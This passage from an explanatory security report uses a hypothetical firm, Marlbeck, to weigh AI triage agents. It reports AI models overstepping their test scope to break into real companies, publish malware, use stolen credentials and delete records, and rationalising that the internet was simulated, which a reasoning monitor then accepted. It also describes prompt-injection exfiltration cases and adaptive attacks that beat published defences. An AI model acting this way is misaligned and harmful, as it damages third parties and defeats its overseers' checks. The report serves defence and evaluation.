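Some thefts could also escape a company's own monitoring. In ShadowLeak, an email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's research agent search a connected Gmail inbox and send the results to an attacker's site. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request carrying the data left from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in records from the user's browser or the company's computers. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no public evidence that anyone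 used it against real victims.

### Prompts that someone else keeps

Many AI providers store prompts and answers for a time, for example to investigate misuse or let users return to old conversations. Anyone who breaks into that store can read them. On January 29, 2025, the security company Wiz reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz contacted it, but Wiz could not rule out that someone else had already copied the data.

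A court can also order a provider to keep prompts it promised to delete. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or customers whose contracts said that OpenAI would store nothing. A contract that says the provider will never store prompts therefore gives stronger protection than one that promises to delete them after 30 days.

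Companies other than the model provider often receive the data too. If Marlbeck buys a triage product, its alerts may pass through the product's vendor, a cloud host and a service that monitors the model's answers, and each may keep a copy. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that 13% of organizations had suffered breaches involving their AI models or applications. The most common incidents came through compromised apps, plug-ins or APIs, the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. The 13% covers several kinds of breach, so the share that exposed stored prompts must be lower. Still, a company that has checked only its model provider's terms has probably missed some places where its prompts are stored.

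### Text that a model memorizes

A language model can also reproduce passages from its training data word for word, which researchers call memorization. By one common definition, a model has memorized a passage if it writes that passage exactly when prompted with the text that came before it in the training data. If the passage is a password, anyone who can guess the preceding text may be able to recover it.

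Commercial models also memorize training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries. Other research has found that larger models memorize more, and that models are much more likely to memorize text that appears many times in their training data. A model is therefore more likely to memorize a server name that appears in thousands of log entries than a password that an analyst pasted once.

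If a company only sends prompts to a hosted model, its data can end up in a model's parameters only if someone later trains a model on those prompts. Answering a question does not change the parameters. When a triage agent repeats a password from an alert, it is copying the password from its context. The password is no longer in the model's input after the session ends, unless the software saves it.

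A model that memorizes its training data can expose a company's confidential information in three situations. An employee may use a consumer account whose settings allow the provider to train on conversations. A security vendor may train a shared product on alerts from all its customers, so one customer's details could appear in another's answers. Or the company may fine-tune a model on its own incident reports and then give access to staff who are not allowed to open those reports. The company cannot then restrict access to one memorized report as it could with a file, and may have to retrain the model without it.

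### How common leaks are

Most of the 2026 figures come from companies that sell protection against leaks. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Too* (Coker, 2026) and *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) describe a survey that BlackFog commissioned. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) and *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging* (Lagonsin, 2026) report counts of data rule violations by two other security companies, Zscaler and Netskope respectively. The National Law Review quotes Verizon's yearly report on data breaches.

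| Measured by | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BlackFog | Survey of 400 security decision-makers at UK and US companies with more than 500 staff | 47% had experienced exposure of sensitive data through an AI tool |
| Zscaler | AI traffic through its own cloud in 2025 | 410 million violations related to ChatGPT, up 99% in a year |
| Netskope | AI-related alerts | Of every 10,000, 8,752 for data sent to AI services and 924 for data that AI services returned to unauthorized users or agents |
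| Verizon | AI use on company devices | 45% of employees used AI regularly, and 67% of users did so through non-corporate accounts |

BlackFog's 47% is much higher than IBM's 13%, but it refers to exposures, which can be as small as one pasted customer record, rather than breaches, which usually involve someone obtaining data without permission. BlackFog's respondents may also not know the true number, because only 48% said they could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools.

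Among the organizations with an incident, 77% said an approved tool was involved, which would be about 36% of the whole sample (0.47 × 0.77). Blocking unapproved services would therefore leave much of the problem in place. Policies alone seem to do little. Although 98% of the organizations had one, 35% said they had written rules on what employees must not enter but no technical means of enforcing them.

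Zscaler counts a violation when its software detects data that breaks a customer's rules. Some violations were probably false alarms, and the software may have blocked others before any data left. Employees sent 93% more data to AI tools over the same period, an increase almost as large as that in ChatGPT violations. This suggests that employees used AI much more but were not much more careless each time they used it.

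About one in eleven of Netskope's alerts was for data that an AI service returned to a user or agent without authorization. This is a share of alerts, so it doesn't measure what share of employees or companies had a leak, but it is some of the only evidence on assistants that reveal internal material. The category is also broader than the clerk's case at Marlbeck, because the clerk had permission to open the file.

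Verizon's figures are the least tied to a product for preventing leaks. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that they cover November 2024 to October 2025 and combine data from many contributors. Employees submitted source code to outside AI models more often than any other type of data. The 45% figure in Verizon's report counts regular AI users, "authorized or not". Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes them as employees using unapproved AI, which overstates the unapproved share.

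None of these sources measures how often an attacker's text has made an assistant send out a company's data. The public evidence on such leaks still consists of flaws that researchers found and vendors fixed.

### Models on the company's own machines

Marlbeck could run an open-weight model on its own servers. Its prompts would then stay off a provider's systems, where a court order or break-in could expose them. This is a real advantage for a SOC, whose prompts contain much that would help an intruder. But Marlbeck would probably keep the prompts to check the agent's work, so it would have its own store of them to protect. An intruder who reached that store would find passwords, machine names and case notes in one place.

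The other three problems would remain to varying degrees. Staff might paste less into outside services if the internal model were good enough, but they would return to ChatGPT if the internal model were slow or gave worse answers. An internal assistant would find the misplaced security report just as easily as a hosted one, because the folder's permissions are the cause.

EchoLeak's method would also work against a model that Marlbeck ran itself, because each step depended on what the assistant read and how its answer was displayed, not on who ran the model. If Marlbeck's model read a planted email and its chat window loaded outside images, the data would leave in the same way. Cutting the server off from the internet would stop it from sending the data directly, but an employee's browser could still send the data when it displayed the answer, so Marlbeck would have to restrict the browser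 as well.

Data can also leave through AI tools that employees install on their own laptops. SC Media's *Shadow AI Epidemic*, an interview about a security product, warns that conventional protection software can overlook local models, agents and browser extensions, leaving gaps for prompt injection and data theft. Prompts to a local model may never leave the laptop, but the security team might not know that an agent is there, which files it can read or where it can send them.

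## Can an AI security tool do harm when nobody is attacking it?

An AI security tool can do damage even if nobody tries to deceive it. In the LogJack tests, some agents ran dangerous commands after reading harmless logs. An agent can also go beyond its task and break into someone else's system. The people who are supposed to check a tool's work can also gradually stop checking it.

### Four tests that reached real companies

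Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* is Anthropic's fullest account of them. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of data called the flag.

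The same outside company built all four exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. No prompt listed which systems a model was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did to real systems | How it ended |
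|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document told staff to install a Python package that did not exist | Published malware under that name on PyPI, then used stolen credentials to enter a security vendor's database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user data and deleted records | The model lost access |
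| Internal research model | The practice machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into neighbouring machines, copied files and installed a remote-control script | The model recognized a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its own target unreachable | Gained administrator access, collected credentials and read one person's data | The model used up its token budget |

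To publish its package on PyPI, Mythos 5 needed an email address, and to get one it needed a phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a number, then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside machines installed the package before PyPI removed it within the hour. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its own credentials in the process, so the model got into a real company through an automated security tool.

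The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up when it lost its target, but the command for ending the task did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine.

### The evidence the models discounted

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. When security scanners began installing the package, Mythos 5 treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

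Anthropic later showed each tool result from that run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only three results, or about 1%. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but the context built up during the run led it to interpret the results differently.

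Signs that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. Anthropic added such signs and reran the moment when the model committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the signs. A blunt statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from using that route, but it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

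Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. A registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference, and the model still acted against the site in about two thirds of reruns. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced that to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read data, while a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero.

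The internal research model did test whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was on a complete replica. It stopped once it recognized a real company's name, which looks like the best behaviour of the four but may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

### How Anthropic judged the incidents

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models behave in ways their developers don't intend. By September it had changed its mind, concluding that the models had pursued the task recklessly and shown bias by interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

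Anthropic says it reached its first judgement because it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a properly isolated test would have prevented all four incidents, and a well-behaved model would have stopped even without that isolation. Both accounts are a company's assessment of its own products. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate.

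In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, it is hard to tell how they would behave on the real internet.

### Similar cases elsewhere

Meta confirmed in August 2026 that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside company's service during testing, "in a manner similar to previously reported instances" (Reuters, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). Meta blamed its evaluation partner for the internet connection (Moon, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, 2026). Google confirmed a similar case in September (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout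 by Google's AI*).

In these cases, the Claude models had only used a connection that someone had left open. A more serious case came earlier, in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

This kind of harm can occur even without a misconfigured connection. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is a far higher rate than the six in 141,006 runs that Anthropic first found. But many of those 141,006 runs may never have reached the internet, so the institute's figure is probably more relevant to a tool that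 works online.

### What this means for an AI penetration tester

Some companies now use AI agents for penetration tests, which are authorized attacks on a company's own systems to find weaknesses before an intruder does. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. An AI penetration tester is given that instruction, and its developer may also have to relax the safeguards that would block an attack.

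Suppose Marlbeck tells such an agent to find a way into its parcel-tracking system. The system uses a mapping company's server and runs in a cloud data centre beside other customers' machines. A removals firm in another county is also called Marlbeck. The agent can reach all of these, and a network address doesn't show whether its owner has agreed to be attacked. If the tracking system crashes during the test, the agent has a reason to look elsewhere, as two of the Claude models did.

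Human testers face the same problem and agree on a written list of permitted targets before they start. Anthropic's prompts had no such list, and the company thinks one would probably have helped. But the tests on Mythos 5 suggest that a written list may not be enough for a long run. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A penetration test can involve hundreds of turns, so Marlbeck would need network controls that block addresses not on the list, whatever the agent does.

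An agent also needs a way to stop without finishing. Anthropic reran the research model's exercise with instructions that allowed it to end a broken task without penalty. The model stopped every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A vendor that rewards its agent only for successful break-ins might be training it to keep going in that situation.

Marlbeck can't count on the victim to raise the alarm. Neither of the first two organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. But in the OpenAI case, the victim noticed first. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it days later, from Hugging Face.

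### Who is liable

The public lawsuits so far concern OpenAI, which developed the models and was running them itself. None addresses the legal position of a company that buys an AI penetration tester and loses control of it.

The closest legal guidance comes from a California law that took effect in January 2026. Under this law, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the legal nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology cited this law in a suit filed in September. The nonprofit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by entering Hugging Face's systems "knowingly and without permission". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

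Because of the word "used", Marlbeck could not defend itself in California by blaming the agent alone if the agent broke into the mapping company's server. The vendor could not use that defence either. Losing it would not by itself make either company liable, because the mapping company would still have to prove the rest of its case. Under the computer crime law, it might struggle to show that Marlbeck acted knowingly if the agent strayed by mistake. A negligence claim might be easier to prove. Marlbeck's contract with the vendor could decide which of them eventually pays, but it could not give the agent permission to enter someone else's server.

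California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 on different grounds, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. In the complaint, the attorney general argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

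If a court accepts the foreseeability argument, it could also affect buyers. A company that sets up an AI penetration tester after so many published incidents would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the agent to go beyond its target.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October 2026. It had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report.

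As of December 6, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The AI Act exempts research, and these incidents happened during testing, so the Act may not cover them. The same sources suggest that the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk. Either way, the inquiries concern model developers' duties and would not settle what a company like Marlbeck owes a firm that its agent attacks.

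### When analysts stop checking

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One type of monitor, a model that reads another model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the argument that the environment was simulated. People who read an AI tool's explanations can make the same kind of mistake. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when available evidence contradicts it.

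The effect on a security team depends on how often the tool is right about real attacks. Let *q* be the share of attacks that the tool identifies. Let *r* be the share of attacks that an analyst catches when the tool's verdict is right, and *w* the share when it is wrong. Together they catch

*q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *w*

Suppose an analyst at Marlbeck catches 70% of attacks alone, 95% when the tool correctly flags them and 20% when it wrongly calls them harmless. With a tool that identifies 60% of attacks, close to the best of the five common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested, the pair catches 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 65%, less than the analyst would catch alone. With a tool that identifies 97%, like their own design, the pair catches about 93%. The tool starts to help when it identifies more than (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or about 67%, of attacks.

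These analyst percentages are invented because few experiments seem to measure *r* and *w* for security analysts. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports one of the larger trials, in which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gave 148 security professionals two alert investigations, with or without an AI agent. Those with the agent were 22% to 29% more accurate and finished 45% to 61% faster. Dropzone AI, which sells the agent, commissioned the study. The headline figures show that the tool can help, but they do not measure how analysts respond when it is wrong.

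*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at one SOC asked a language model during their work over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain commands or improve their writing, and made the important decisions themselves. This is fairly reassuring, but the model answered only when asked, whereas a triage agent that attaches a verdict to every alert gives analysts an answer before they have looked at the evidence.

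### What doctors do with wrong advice

The best experiments on wrong AI advice come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors, all trained to use AI, into two groups and gave them six cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group got advice without errors, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. Because the errors affected only half the cases, the loss on those cases may have been about twice the overall difference of 11.6 points.

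An earlier experiment found a much larger effect. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still misrated more than half of the scans that came with wrong suggestions.

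The same effect probably occurs in security work, but its size probably differs. Analysts, like radiologists, pick out rare dangerous cases from many harmless ones, and they often have less time for each. But an analyst who doubts a verdict can search for more records, while the radiologists had only the scan. About a quarter of the suggestions in the mammography study were wrong, which gave careful radiologists a chance to grow suspicious. An analyst who has seen a triage agent make 500 correct decisions in a row has less reason to check the next one.

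### Losing the skill, or never gaining it

People may also get worse at a task they leave to a tool. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, 795 before the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel and 648 afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Allowing for sampling error alone, the drop could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The study was observational, so changes in workload or in which patients had examinations without AI could explain some of the drop.

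New staff may never acquire the skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code.

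That was a single short session, so it does not show whether the gap would last. But the situation resembles that of a new tier 1 analyst, who learns what normal activity looks like by working through hundreds of dull alerts. If the agent closes those alerts at Marlbeck, junior analysts see mainly the difficult ones and have less practice to draw on. Marlbeck might not notice the problem until the model provider has an outage or the model refuses to analyse a suspicious file, and nobody on the night shift can do the work unaided.

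## Which defences lower these risks, and by how much?

Five kinds of defence can protect Marlbeck's triage agent. Software can screen each alert's text before the model reads it, and the model's developer can train the model to resist planted instructions. Marlbeck can limit the agent's permissions, check its output before it takes effect, or require a person's approval. Most measurements cover screening and training, which a determined attacker can usually get around.

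### Screening the input

The simplest filter blocks known attack phrases. David C warns against relying on this kind of filter, because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways. Other filters are classifiers trained on examples of harmless and malicious prompts. Some defences instead leave the text in place and tell the model how to treat it. Spotlighting marks which parts of the prompt to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

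Developers often test these defences on a fixed set of known attacks, and many report that almost none of the attacks succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested twelve published defences against attackers who adapt. The attacking programs sent the defended model a text, scored its response, revised the text and tried again. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

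| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text or repeats the task | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to prevent harmful answers | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on harmful requests | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on planted instructions | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on planted instructions | 96% |
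| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters the text with a classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different task and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Spotlighting and sandwiching let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. RPO and Circuit Breakers matter less to a SOC because they mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules.

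The rates come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. They are also close to a worst case, because the attackers had large computing budgets and those attacking the filters saw each filter's confidence score, which an outsider sending requests to Marlbeck's web server would not see. However, the human competitors did better than the attacking programs. On a selected set of tasks, the programs succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans, taken together, succeeded on all of them.

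Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence, because filters are easy to install and stop some careless attacks. Filters may not do even that in a SOC, since the guardrails in Shah's LogJack tests missed nearly all the planted log text even though the attacker had not adapted to them.

### Training the model to resist

Developers also use examples of planted instructions to train models to ignore them. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The model became highly resistant to GPT-Red, but this is weaker evidence that it would resist attackers it never trained against.

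The variety of the training attacks matters more than their number. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat one attack many times. Nasr and colleagues draw a similar lesson from image classifiers, which gained real protection only when developers kept generating new attacks throughout training, as with the hardened malware detectors.

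Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has the most detailed recent results. One test used a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack competitions. In one competition, according to Dziemian (2026), 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. The benchmark contains 1,804 of the competitors' attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

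A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest success rate after fifteen attempts, at 9.2%, and most others fell between 24% and 53%.

Those attacks were fixed in advance, but Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended thinking on. Probes are Anthropic filters that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them.

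| Model | Older attacker | Older attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 2.4% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 resisted the older attacker better than Fable 5.1 did, but did much worse against the stronger one. A buyer who compared the two models using only one attacker could therefore choose the wrong model. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test, because a real intruder rarely knows the target's setup or gets 200 attempts.

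Multiplying the failure rates of two layers can give a misleading estimate of their combined value. For example, against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped about 80% of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 5 but only about 19% of those that would have succeeded against Sonnet 5. Attacks subtle enough to fool Sonnet may also have been subtle enough to pass the probes.

### When a weaker model answers

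A separate classifier sends requests that might help with cyberattacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1's results partly reflect how well Opus 4.8 resists attacks. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and no attack succeeded in the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64%, including every request where an attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks in all 2,826 requests it answered.

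Those zeros may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance to planted text, since the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attack texts before the newer model saw them. Marlbeck's alerts are full of database attacks and stolen passwords, which could trigger the same classifier, so the company could buy the newer model for its resistance and often get answers from an older one. Anthropic did not test SOC alerts here, and a verified security customer might have different safeguards, so Marlbeck would need to find out which model answers its alerts.

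Figures for OpenAI's models are less detailed. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. Nearly all planted text in a SOC is indirect, so the relevant failure rate is about 2.9%. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's tests differ from Anthropic's, so comparing the percentages does not show which company's models are safer. The security company PromptArmor claims that attacks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

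### Ten attempts at 12%

A low failure rate per attempt offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each attempt has a 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.88<sup>10</sup>, or about 72%. A 12% success rate is realistic for a defended system. Pandey and Bhujang measured an average of 11.8% with their best defence for logs, and Fable 5.1 with probes let through 12.8% of the stronger attacker's attempts. To keep the chance of a successful attack below 5% over ten attempts, Marlbeck would need a rate of about 0.5% per attempt.

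In practice, attempts are often related. If an intruder sends the same text ten times and the model reacts the same way each time, the chance of success stays at 12%. Some tasks are also much easier to attack than others. VentureBeat reports that in one test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Independent attempts, each with a 17.8% chance of success, would have reached that level by the eighth.

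The Shade results show the same clustering. With the probes on, 2.05% of the older attacker's attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If those successes had been spread evenly, about 39 of the 40 scenarios would have had at least one success in 200 attempts, but only 18 did. A company's risk therefore depends heavily on whether its own use of the tool is easy to attack, which an average rate does not show.

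The 72% estimate for ten attempts could also be too low, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt.

A security team can change the odds by reacting to failures. David C recommends logging and responding to failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need to refine an attack before it works. Let *d* be the chance that a failed attempt leads Marlbeck to block the intruder for good. The intruder's chance of ever succeeding is then

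*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* at 12% and *d* at 30%, this is about 31%, however many attempts the intruder makes. The 30% is invented, and an intruder who can return from another address isn't really blocked. Still, the calculation shows that a team can gain as much from noticing failed attacks as from a somewhat better filter.

### The privileges of a stranger

When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule David C credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An email assistant that reads a stranger's message should be able to do only what the company would let that stranger do.

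Marlbeck lets a stranger only request web pages and look up parcels, so once the triage agent has read a visitor's browser description, the rule forbids it to block addresses or disable accounts. Taken strictly, the rule also forbids searching the SIEM or closing the alert, which would make the agent useless for triage. Marlbeck therefore has to decide which exceptions carry an acceptable risk.

Searching the SIEM is a reasonable exception if the agent has no way to send the results outside the company. Closing alerts is riskier because it may hide an intrusion from analysts, even though it changes nothing on the network. Marlbeck could let the agent raise the priority of any alert but close only minor ones, leaving the rest for an analyst.

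Many alerts contain text from several people. An alert about a suspicious email to Marlbeck's finance director might quote both the director and the sender, and the agent should then have only the sender's privileges. The restriction has to last as long as the text remains in the model's context and should cover any notes the agent saves from the session.

Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, since a prompt cannot guarantee them. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, a system that enforces them in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs go through to open files and network connections. Planted text cannot change Argus's decisions, and the method works with any model. But if the agent has permission to change the firewall, checking permissions alone will not show that a stranger chose the address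 to block.

### Planning before reading

The rule leaves open how an agent can do useful work with text it must not trust. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar principle, that untrusted text should not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects once an agent has read it. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle, each of which gives up some flexibility.

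| Design | How it works | What the agent loses | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | It cannot use what it finds | Misuse a listed action through the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | It cannot choose a new step from the results | Change what goes into a planned action, such as an email's text |
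| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | It can do only tasks that split into separate parts | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | A planner with tools never sees outside text, and a reader without tools processes it | The planner cannot reason about the content | Change what the reader writes |
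| Code then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and readers | The program must allow for every case in advance | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | Later steps cannot refer to the request | Plant instructions in the data that the query returns |

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025, combines the planner and reader with a written program. At Marlbeck, an analyst might ask it to summarize the day's failed logins and post the summary to the team's chat channel:

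1. The planner sees only the analyst's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that searches the SIEM, gives the results to the reader and posts the reader's summary.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. The search results go into a variable that the planner never opens.
3. The reader, which has no tools, turns the results into a summary.
4. The software keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the call against the company's policies, such as a ban on sending log data outside Marlbeck.

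An instruction hidden in a username can corrupt the summary, but it cannot add a fifth step that disables an account, because the program was complete before any model read the username.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the CaMeL defence in teams of agents, where one agent delegates work to others, using 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL in every agent. GPT-4.1 had the largest drop, from 36.1% to 0.5%.

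CaMeL lowered agents' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a separate set of 112 professional tasks. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One reason is that the planner has to write the code that handles a search result before seeing the result. It therefore needs an exact description of the format, and it cannot change its approach if the result is unexpected.

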